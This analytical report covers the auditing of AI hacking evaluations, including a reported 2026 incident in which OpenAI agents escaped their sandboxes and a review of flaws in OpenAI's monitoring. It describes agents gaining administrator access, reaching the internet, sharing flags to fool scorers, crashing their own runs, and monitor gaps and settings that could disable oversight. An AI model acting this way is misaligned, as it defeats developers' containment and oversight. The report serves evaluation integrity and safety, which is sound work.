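The signed report therefore attests that a genuine chip started a particular set of software, but not that the software is free of flaws. The lowest layers are closed source, so both sides have to trust the chipmaker for those. Trask and colleagues argue that cheating would take collusion between the chipmaker and the cloud provider. In the pilot, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model, so an evaluator worried about Google would have been relying mostly on the chipmaker.

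Several kinds of insider manipulation remain possible. The model's weights arrive after the hardware has measured the software, so a developer could submit a different version from the one it plans to release. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking the submitted model's hash or digital signature before a test, which works if someone also checks the released model against the same value. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* reports a commercial version of this idea, in which Microsoft's confidential service for running AI models publishes a policy, verifiable by outsiders, that lists the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions.

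Before the test, the prompts are also on the evaluator's own computers, where an employee could leak them. The enclave's host has one special power, the ability to turn it off, and a host who expected a bad result could do this to discard a run. The list of runs therefore needs to include every enclave that anyone started. The evaluator could also repeat the test and report only the best result.

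Investigators can reread the transcripts of an ordinary test months later. To preserve secrecy, this design returns only total scores to the evaluator, so there may be very little left to examine if someone doubts the result. Both pilots used prompts and answers, whereas a break-in exercise, in which an agent works on other machines for hours, would need much more software inside the enclave, and both sides would have to check all of it.

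### Auditing the whole organisation

The same managers control nearly all of a developer's internal safeguards. If those managers want a score below 50%, having one employee run the test, another approve it and a third repeat it may not help much. Outside audit is the check on the whole organisation, and its value depends on what the organisation lets the auditors see.

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI's July incident is an example of such an arrangement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR had said a full investigation would need. The table compares this access with the terms described in METR's report.

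| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had shut that model off, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either |
| Complete transcripts or the original environments | A copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI supplied data on request and gave no direct access to its systems |
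| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site, in three visits |

OpenAI also chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI asked for the last one, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope.

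METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR kept the right to say whether a removal had affected anything important, and it states that none did, except where noted in the report.

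Critics object that an investigation on these terms isn't independent. The company under investigation set the dates, supplied the evidence and edited the result, and it could refuse to invite the investigators next time. The critics want a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents, to have compulsory access to AI developers once an incident is serious enough. The Board can demand records and testimony, and it writes its own conclusions even though the companies involved help with the technical work. US law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to hide things.

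METR partly addresses this in a footnote. Its work depends on good relations with the companies, and it doesn't want to discourage them from sharing information about serious incidents. It acknowledges that these concerns influenced its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its conclusions.

The footnote supports the critics' case at least as much as it weakens it. An accident board wouldn't need to worry about whether an airline would invite it back. But no such board had the power to enter OpenAI in July, and without METR's investigation there would probably have been only OpenAI's own account. Voluntary access also achieved something, because OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the evidence that METR had reported. The critics seem right about what the rules should be, but METR's choice looks reasonable while those rules don't exist.

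An audit like this might catch a dishonest employee who left a gap that the auditors could find by checking against a second record. METR discovered this way that its first set of transcripts was incomplete. But both records came from OpenAI, so an employee who controlled both could have kept them consistent. Auditors who can copy records directly from the systems are much better able to detect this kind of manipulation.

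A colleague may also notice something that no record shows. Tlaie and Farrell recommend confidentiality agreements for auditors, but warn that these should not weaken whistleblower protections.

### The October review

METR and Redwood also tried closer access between 21 July and 11 August, when each sent a researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. The review shows what outsiders can find when allowed to read a company's code, though it did not cover a closed test environment. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

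The evaluators published a summary on 22 October. They had found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to do anything the person running them could do. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* adds that two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. An insider could presumably have used those settings too, which is a good reason to require two people to approve any change to them.

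The review also estimated that 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, which left up to a quarter of it outside the monitoring system.

The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. The terms were stricter in one respect than in some earlier reviews, because the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. The evaluators expect more openness in future. The companies, for their part, worry that evaluators working on site could carry secrets to a rival.

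OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. Verification would mean retrying each attack on the repaired system, then looking for close variants that the repair might have missed. The review also describes the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while the evaluators were there. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, three weeks before the summary came out.

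## Finding faults in tasks, scorers and infrastructure

The 60% score could be wrong even if nobody broke in, nobody altered the records and the model didn't cheat. One task may have had no solution, and in another the machine may have run out of memory just before the agent finished. Most instrument faults lower a score. In a test for dangerous skills, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

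| Fault | What happens | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | No agent can solve it, however skilled | Down |
| Missing file | The task depends on something the agent can't get | Down |
| Scorer too strict | It rejects right answers | Down |
| Scorer too lenient | It accepts wrong answers, or right ones reached by a forbidden route | Up |
| Time or memory limit too tight | The run ends before the agent finishes | Down |
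| Wrong model settings | The wrong version runs, or a safety filter is on | Usually down |
| Overloaded machines | Commands run slowly or fail | Down, by an amount that varies from day to day |

A tight limit is a fault only if it conflicts with the claim the test is meant to support. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 reached *ExploitGym*'s two-hour limit on 36% of the tasks and Claude Mythos Preview on 24%. This doesn't matter for a claim about what the models can do in two hours, but it makes both models' scores too low for a claim about the most they can do.

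Runs can also end early when nobody has set a limit. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on OpenAI's message board stopped at the same time. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended the runs before the agents could submit anything. If the scorer counted those runs as failures, the infrastructure probably caused the failures.

### The 198 tasks that no model solved

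It is hard to tell whether a break-in exercise has a solution. Wang and colleagues had an input that triggers the flaw in each of *ExploitGym*'s 898 tasks. This shows that the flaw is real, but not that anyone could use it to break in. The best proof that a task can be solved would be a working attack. Some of the Linux tasks came with one, but not every task in the set has one, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible. They also see an advantage in the missing solutions, since an agent can't have learned an attack that nobody has published.

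Some tasks are impossible for reasons that are easy to fix once somebody notices them. Many of the original target programs contained a checking tool that stops the program at the first memory error, which would have blocked every attack, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the programs without it. Other tasks are impossible because of the flaw the agent has to exploit. The agent that started July's main message board concluded, after hours of work, that its task was impossible because the target program throws away the output of the faulty code.

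OpenAI later counted the tasks for which no model had ever produced a correct answer, across many attempts. There were 198, or 22% of the total. Suppose a model solves 539 tasks:

539 / 898 = 60%, but 539 / 700 = 77%.

The correct figure is 60% if all 198 tasks are hard but solvable, and 77% if all of them are impossible. It is probably somewhere between the two. Leaving out all 198 would remove not only the broken tasks but also the hardest solvable ones, and a large jump in ability would show up on those solvable tasks.

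With the limit for a wide release at 50%, a model that solves between 351 and 449 tasks is over the limit if the tester leaves out the 198 tasks, but not if the tester keeps them in.

*ExploitGym*'s developers have a higher estimate. According to METR, they think 30% to 40% of the tasks, or about 270 to 360, are impossible to solve through the intended flaw. If they are right, models in OpenAI's tests must have produced correct answers to at least 70 to 160 of these.

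The simplest explanation is that the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check which flaw an agent had used, so a break-in by any route counted. Other routes accounted for 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 flags in Wang and colleagues' runs.

Cheating could also explain part of the gap. Within hours of setting up their message board, the July agents had worked out the flags without breaking into anything. METR believes OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those flags, but METR didn't carefully investigate what the agents submitted. The developers' estimate may also be too high. OpenAI could narrow this down by checking the stored transcripts to see how models reached their solutions, starting with the tasks that models have solved only once or twice.

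### How a broken task leads to cheating

An impossible task should simply count as a failure, but it can also change what the agent does. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198. The other 7% came from the remaining 700 tasks, so a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

An agent given an impossible task runs out of legitimate approaches and, if its training rewarded persistence, keeps looking for others. In *ExploitGym*, a natural next step is to download another version of the target program or look for a published attack. METR says that searching for these drew agents to the package service, where they found one another. One agent recognised that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the scope of its task, but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

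Faulty tasks in training can strengthen the habit. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, although the interface gave it no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. On 8 May, an agent with no internet access was given a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online, and it tried to get out through the package service. OpenAI had not intended either task to be impossible, and says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task has a proper solution.

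An impossible task doesn't make cheating inevitable. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. Even if there were only 20,000, and the tasks were spread evenly among them, about 4,400 would have had one of the 198 tasks, but only about 1,200 agents used the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, so removing every broken task would reduce the problem but not end it.

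Broken tasks distort comparisons between models when the scorer accepts false answers. Suppose two models are equally skilled, but 20 of 100 tasks are impossible and a lenient scorer accepts false answers to them. If one model submits false answers and the other honestly fails those tasks, the dishonest model finishes 20 points ahead.

### What audits of other tests found

Other tests besides *ExploitGym* have had broken tasks. SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair old faults in public software, was created by screening tasks from an earlier version. In 2024, experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 of those tasks, with three people to a task, and kept 500.

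OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) describes a second audit, covering the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task separately, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault, present in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that rejected working repairs unless they were written in one particular way.

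The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full 500 were faulty despite the earlier review. The true share may be higher, because tasks whose tests accept wrong answers look solved, and an audit of failures is unlikely to find them.

A strict test doesn't affect all models equally. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original repair can pass a test that accepts only that repair, while a model that writes a different but correct one fails.

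In the same post, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a temporary replacement. Five months later, it audited that benchmark too. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, again partly because their tests were too strict.

Mathematics benchmarks can also contain errors, even though each answer is either right or wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has had to correct errors in FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult problems. If the stored answer to a problem is wrong, the scorer marks every correct answer wrong.

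### The same model on different machines

A test with sound tasks can still give different scores on different machines. Anthropic measured this with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the machines with the most resources and those with the least. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. With such a gap, the same model could score 47% on one machine and 53% on another, which would matter if the release limit fell between those scores.

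ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared six levels of resources. Raising resources to about three times the amount a task specified mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of runs, and the score barely changed. Above that level, agents began to solve tasks they couldn't solve before.

Adding memory therefore repairs the test only up to a point, after which it makes the test easier. The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

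Even a generous processor allowance may not help if many agents share it. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) cites a measurement in which sandboxes that shared processors took 1.22 times as long to run as those with their own. At that rate, an agent that spent a two-hour limit entirely on waiting for its sandbox would get only as much done as it could in about 98 minutes with its own processors.

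Settings can affect a score as much as the machines that run the test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the software that operates the agent shifted GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

A filter left on by mistake can be easier to spot because it often produces an error message, but the tester must still decide how to score the runs it stopped. In *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a test of whether agents can speed up AI systems, the provider's safety filter stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on 10 of 20 tasks. Claude's published averages cover only the other ten, and would have been half as high if the stopped runs had counted as zeros. Leaving out the stopped runs ignores half the test, but counting them as zeros treats the filter's effect as a lack of skill, so readers need to know how many runs the filter stopped.

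*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents make programs run faster, has a written rule for failed runs. It leaves out a run if an outside service or the infrastructure interrupted it, but counts the run if the agent used up the memory. If those runs were left out too, an agent about to fail could raise its percentage by crashing its machine, which would remove the task from the total. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents seem to have crashed their own runs in July, though they did so while experimenting with ways to fool the scorer.

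### How to look for a fault

The search begins with known-answer tests, in which the tester runs a reference solution through the whole setup, on the same machines and under the same limits as the model. If the solution fails, the tester can tell that something is broken without knowing anything about the model.

A reference solution that passes its task's tests is only weak evidence that the tests are sound. In SWE-bench, each task's tests have to fail on the original code and pass once the reference solution is applied. Tests that wrongly reject every other correct solution can still meet that condition. To find them, the tester needs a second solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the reference solution.

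The tester then submits answers that should fail, including an empty one, a wrong one and a right one reached by a forbidden route. Some scorers have a check of this kind built in. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes CyberGym, in which an agent must find an input that crashes a faulty program. The scorer also runs the input on the repaired version. If the repaired version crashes too, the agent hasn't found the intended flaw and gets no credit.

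When the scorer is an AI model, people have to supply the known answers. Wang and colleagues labelled 58 successful break-ins by hand, recording whether the agent had used the intended flaw. One AI judge matched all 58 labels, though its error rate could still be as high as 5%. The other, which was the only judge for Claude Mythos Preview's runs, matched 56. It wrongly accepted two of the 28 break-ins (7%) that had used a different flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes probably used a different flaw.

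Known-answer tests show whether the apparatus works today. The tester reruns a reference model to find out whether the apparatus has changed since the last test. The tester should hold the model's weights, so that no provider can update it unnoticed. If the model's score falls, the cause is probably in the apparatus.

Reference values measured only before the trials begin can't be used to detect changes in the machines during the trials. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) measured its reference speeds three times before any agent ran, then used the same values for all 1,755 trials. This puts every agent on the same scale. But if the machines had slowed down halfway through, the agents tested later would have looked worse, and no one could have identified the cause from the fixed values.

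Scores also vary by chance, and measuring how much requires repeated runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0 requires at least five attempts at each task. Even so, *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings* finds that in 24 of 25 pairs of adjacent entries on the benchmark's public leaderboard, the difference in score is too small to distinguish from noise.

If a change is larger than the noise, the tester replaces one component at a time and runs the test again. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reran SWE-bench Pro in a stricter environment that hid each project's history and blocked most internet access, then compared the scores with those from the usual environment. Such a comparison can show that the environment affects scores, but a tester would have to add each restriction separately to find out which one made the difference.

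Finally, the tester has to read the failed runs. In *ExploitGym*, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, solved 15. Wang and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the newer model often gave up early because it had concluded that the flaw was unusable. It averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was also run at a lower reasoning setting, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the model itself. The tester should read some successful runs too, because a lenient scorer can record failures as successes.

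### A faulty scorer or a weaker model?

Suppose version A of a model solved 60 of 100 tasks in September, and version B solved 48 in October, which put it below the release limit. But the staff also updated the scorer between the two tests. They kept the old scorer and all the answers, so they can grade both sets of answers with both scorers.

| | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Version A's answers | 60 | 49 |
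| Version B's answers | 59 | 48 |

Changing the scorer lowers the score by 11 points for either version of the model, while changing the model lowers it by one point with either scorer. Almost the whole drop comes from the scorer. Chance can't explain the 11 points, because both scorers graded the same answers.

If the model had become weaker, version A would have scored 60 with both scorers and version B 48 with both. The staff would then have needed more runs, because a 12-point drop between two single runs of 100 tasks could be due to chance. The typical chance difference between two such runs can be as large as about 7 points. With five runs of each version, it falls to about 3 points, and a 12-point drop would be hard to explain by chance.

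The table doesn't show which scorer is right, since the old one may have accepted 11 wrong answers. The staff therefore test both scorers on 50 answers they know are right and 50 they know are wrong. The old scorer makes no mistakes. The new one rejects nine right answers, all ending with a blank line. The staff then read version B's 11 disputed answers and find that each contains the correct flag followed by a blank line. Version B's score is therefore 59%, well above the limit.

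A reference model can reveal only the faults that affect its own answers. If only version B had ended its answers with blank lines, the new scorer would have given version A its usual 60, and a tester who relied on version A as the reference model would have concluded that the scorer was fine.

This method works for scorers because the tester can regrade old answers. A memory shortage affects the answers themselves, so regrading isn't enough, and the tester has to run both versions on both sets of machines.

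### When someone imitates a fault

These tests identify the component that changed the score, but they provide little evidence of intent. The table would look the same if an employee had deliberately made the scorer reject blank lines. Crude manipulation can still be detectable, because accidental faults and deliberate changes tend to spoil different runs.

Suppose an employee discards 25 successful runs as machine failures, which lowers the success rate from 60 out of 100 to 35 out of 75, or 47%. If the machines had failed at random, the discarded runs should succeed about as often when rerun as the remaining runs did, so about 12 of the 25 should succeed. But if a model that solved a task once has an 85% chance of solving it again, about 21 will succeed. Real machine failures would probably push the number below 12, because longer runs have more time to crash, and in *ExploitGym*, GPT-5.5's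 successful runs averaged 50 minutes, compared with 70 for all its runs.

The employee could discard some failures as well, to make the losses look random. Let s be the number of discarded successes and t the number of discarded failures. To bring the score below 50%, the employee needs

(60 − s) / (100 − s − t) < 1/2, which means s > 20 + t.

Each discarded failure therefore requires discarding one more success. An employee who discards 10 failures must also discard at least 31 successes, and then explain why at least 41 of 100 runs are missing.

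A more careful manipulator would choose a fault that naturally affects successes, such as a shorter time limit. This stops runs that would have succeeded slowly, hardly changes the failures, and may look like an attempt to save money. Rerunning the test with the old limit would show how much the change affected the results, but not why someone made it.

An employee who knows which 50 right answers the staff will use in the known-answer tests can also make the scorer accept those and still reject other right answers. The tester can prevent this by writing new answers after the staff have finalized the scorer's code, and by mixing them with real ones so that the scorer can't treat them differently.

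If a fault could still be either a mistake or manipulation after these checks, the timing of the change that caused it may be the best remaining evidence. A strict rule that someone added in March, before anyone had tested the model, is probably a mistake. The same rule is much more suspicious if someone added it an hour after the first results showed the model on track to score 60%. The tester can correct the score without knowing which it was, but someone who had no part in the change should make the repair.

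## Full diagnostics before tests resume

Suppose the investigator finds that agents inflated the 60% score by sharing answers through the package service. The fastest way back to work is to close that route and run the 100 tasks again. A full diagnostic takes longer, because it examines the whole apparatus before tests resume, including the parts that seem to have worked. The argument for it has three premises:

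1. A breach shows that someone or something had the skill and the access to cause it.
2. The route that the investigator found may not be the only one.
3. Stolen credentials, altered files or other material may remain after the repair.

If all three hold, closing the known route isn't enough to justify a restart. The case for examining the whole apparatus also requires that a second route or a leftover credential could be anywhere the culprit could reach, and that at first nobody knows how far that was. The argument doesn't apply to parts the investigator can show were out of reach, such as a set of task files on a disconnected machine.

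A breach is also evidence about the environment in general. Suppose a developer thinks its environment is probably sound (80%), with a 10% chance of a breach in any month, but may be weak (20%), with a 60% chance. The overall chance of a breach in a given month is then

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%.

By Bayes' rule, a breach raises the probability that the environment is weak from 20% to 60%, and it raises the chance of another breach next month to 40%. If closing the known route halves that chance, it falls to 20%, the same as before the breach. The repair has removed a real weakness, but the developer has no more reason for confidence than it had then.

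### The restart of 7 July

OpenAI's first restart in July 2026 is a good test of the premises. On 5 July, after agents gained administrator access to the package service, OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It then rebuilt the service, withdrawing the shared credential from new research runs, blocking the paths agents had used to become administrators and restricting the requests agents could make. The new service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and cyber tests resumed the next day. Agents reached the internet 46 hours and 50 minutes after the rebuild.

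The first premise clearly held at OpenAI. Agents running on its internal research model had taken part in the June break-in, and the resumed tests gave that model the same kind of task again, with a rebuilt copy of the same service. The premise is weaker when someone has left the boundary open by mistake. The models in Irregular's tests needed no special skill to get online, so correcting the setting solved more of the problem there than it would have at OpenAI.

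The second premise was also true. The repair fixed the weakness it was designed for, and attempts to become administrator on 9 July failed. But agents had already reached the internet through a separate flaw, and on 13 July another flaw let them become administrators again.

Part of the problem was that OpenAI had not yet connected its earlier warnings, so the July work focused on administrator access. One team may know about a route that another team's repair list omits. Even the message board was removed only as a side effect of the rebuild, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

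The evidence for the third premise is less direct. The access material that agents reused on 19 July included a copy of the service's signing key, which creates valid credentials. The copy was in a part of the service that anyone inside could read. But agents stole the key on 13 July, so the copy probably dates from after the rebuild and isn't evidence that the rebuild left anything behind. Still, fixing only the 13 July flaw would have failed, because later agents didn't need it.

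The rebuild may have removed more than responders knew about. OpenAI says responders found an unauthorised account on 5 July, while its timeline lists two that agents had created on 26 June. Replacing the whole service presumably removed both, whereas deleting only the account responders found might have left the other in place.

The rebuild could not remove what the models had learned. The agents that set up the second message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the internet route were in use. A developer can replace a server with a clean copy, but a release test has to use the model that is up for release. In that case, the repaired boundary must hold against an agent that already habitually looks for ways through it.

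### OpenAI's repairs and pauses after July

The company's later responses were much broader.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Blocked *ExploitGym* from running, denied research runs all outbound network access at first, and removed the package service from their environment |
| 23 July | Reported that it had shut down every run involving the internal research model's family |
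| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of that model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found and shut down another saved version from the same family |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in training of its latest models intended for release |
| 20 September | Began an 11-day pause in training and testing of its most capable models |
| 1 October | Resumed, with the training environments offline |
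| 18 November | Published a policy covering models from training to release |

From 20 July, OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the whole cluster containing those machines, including its database and storage. It did not try to decide which files in the cluster were still trustworthy.

The saved version found on 29 July, six days after everything was reported off, had been handling little traffic. A list of running models, like the list of test runs, needs checking against the requests the computers actually served.

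OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August restart. The company had first stopped using its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided whether each workload (one kind of job, such as a particular test or training run) could resume. The strictest rules applied to cyber work and to Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. Many workloads had still not resumed by 18 August, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

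These stronger controls did not prevent the next escape. In September, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model contacted an outside chatbot and that, according to OpenAI, a monitoring model detected this.

Press accounts disagree about when the pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated report, gives 2 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. OpenAI's November policy also gives 20 September, so the "2" in NDTV's report is probably a typo for "20".

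During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes three kinds of weakness they found: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. OpenAI had already spent two months strengthening the environment when the agents found these weaknesses. They are the best evidence for the second premise, because deliberate attacks revealed them without an accident.

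OpenAI says that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". The agents could still have found a difficult route that the monitors would miss, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. OpenAI repaired what it found before resuming tests, but its assurance about the routes still rests on its own account.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI had concluded that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models. OpenAI's 18 November policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*, relies on sandboxes during research, and on alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model internally. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI now monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools.

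### A restart procedure

Computer security has faced the same problem for decades. In its 2012 guide to handling security incidents (replaced in 2025), NIST warned that attackers often return to a system they have broken into, or attack other systems in the same organisation in a similar way. In its 2024 Cybersecurity Framework, NIST advises organisations to verify backups before restoring from them, verify the restored systems, and use set criteria to declare a recovery finished. This guidance mainly covers restoring a service safely. A test environment also has to give a trustworthy score, so the procedure below adds checks on the records and the scorer.

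1. Stop every run that shares a service, a credential or a model with the affected one. Stopping one agent in July would have left the others with everything it had posted on the message board.

2. Preserve the evidence before anyone cleans up. Staff disconnect the machines but leave them on until they have copied the memory. They also copy disks, transcripts, network rules and the contents of shared services, and store hashes of the copies elsewhere.

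3. Define the affected period. OpenAI opened its security incident on 5 July, but agents had gained administrator access 9 days earlier, reached the internet 40 days earlier and written the first stray file 76 days earlier. The longest period is the safest guide to what needs examining. The end can be uncertain too. On 9 July, agents obtained access tokens from the rebuilt service that were valid for a year, so closing the route they used would not by itself have ended their access.

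4. Rebuild from trusted copies made before the affected period, after checking their hashes. Even a genuine copy can contain a flaw. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's red-teaming exposed one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A tester who installed the latest release would have installed the flaw as well.

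5. Replace the credentials, including the keys that create them. New passwords would not have stopped the agents of 19 July, who could make their own credentials. This step comes after the rebuild, because a compromised machine could leak the replacements.

6. Run the boundary, record and known-answer checks on the rebuilt apparatus, using a scripted program instead of the model. If one fails, staff return to the rebuild.

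7. Attack the repaired system, fix what the attackers find, and attack it again.

8. Get approval from someone outside the team that runs the test.

9. Resume in stages, with written rules for stopping.

OpenAI's July restart included parts of the second, fourth and fifth steps. The company's public accounts don't describe any attempt to attack the rebuilt service before tests resumed.

### When has the attack gone far enough?

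Attackers can always keep looking, so the tester needs some way to estimate what they have missed. One method comes from counting wild animals. Two teams attack the system separately and compare their lists. If the first team finds a weaknesses, the second finds b, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ a × b / m.

Suppose the first team finds 12 weaknesses and the second finds 10, with six in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the teams have found 16 different weaknesses, so about four remain undiscovered.

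The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The error would be worse if both teams consisted of agents running on the same model, since they would probably miss the same weaknesses. The estimate is therefore more useful for warning that weaknesses remain than for deciding that tests can resume. If the two teams' lists barely overlap, many weaknesses probably remain undiscovered.

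### Who approves the restart

The staff who run a test often have a deadline, and they may have made the mistake that caused the breach, so the restart should be approved by someone who has no deadline to meet and didn't cause the breach. In its August technical report, OpenAI promised to clarify who may pause an activity and who may approve restoring it.

The approver also needs documentation to judge. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the pause, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any advanced training run that rewards successful attempts. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear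 power.

Someone inside the company but outside the team is better placed than the team, but still answers to the same management. In mid-November, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that their access is much narrower than the company had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

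Whoever approves a restart would need to see internal messages as well as the repair team's documents, because the messages may contain warnings that the team has missed. The approver would also need the authority to refuse the restart, which an assessor doesn't need.

### Stages and stop rules

After approval, testing might resume with ten short runs, followed by stages of 100 and then 1,000. A clean stage is limited evidence. By the earlier calculation for blocked connection attempts, 100 clean runs are still compatible with a breach in about 3% of runs, which would mean 600 breaches in a campaign of 20,000. Starting small helps mainly because fewer agents can use or share a weakness before someone notices it.

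Runs should increase in length as well as number. Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, so an apparatus might handle a thousand short runs well and still fail during long ones.

A stop rule is a condition, written before the test, that halts it without further debate. For the break-in exercise, the rules might require a halt if:

- An agent contacts a destination that is not on the permitted list.
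- An account or file appears in a shared service and nobody can explain it.
- A decoy credential triggers an alert.
- A known-answer test gives the wrong result.
- A monitor or log stops working.

After a halt, the tester goes back to the first step of the restart procedure instead of restarting only the affected run, because the problem may extend beyond that run.

OpenAI requires staff to pause an activity unless they can dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Its monitoring system aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, so about an hour could pass between detection and a pause.

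Pausing the activity after an hour would have been quick enough to interrupt much of July's break-in, since the agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to administrative access across several clusters. But it would have been too slow to prevent some steps. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on the message board 26 minutes after one of its machines first disclosed internal data, so a pause after an hour would have come too late to keep them secret.

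OpenAI's newer system, Control Room, can act faster. According to The Insider, the software running a model needs Control Room's permission before generating a response. Once someone stops a workload, permission lapses within 35 seconds. The monitoring model can also trigger a stop itself. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November policy, says work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Nobody then has to spend 30 minutes deciding whether the alert is real.

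If Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers until it works again. This is the right choice for a risky test, because an agent or intruder who disables the control only causes an interruption. However, an ordinary fault can also stop everyone's work. Control Room does not cover models that run outside it, such as a forgotten copy like the one found on 29 July. OpenAI says it continually checks for such models.

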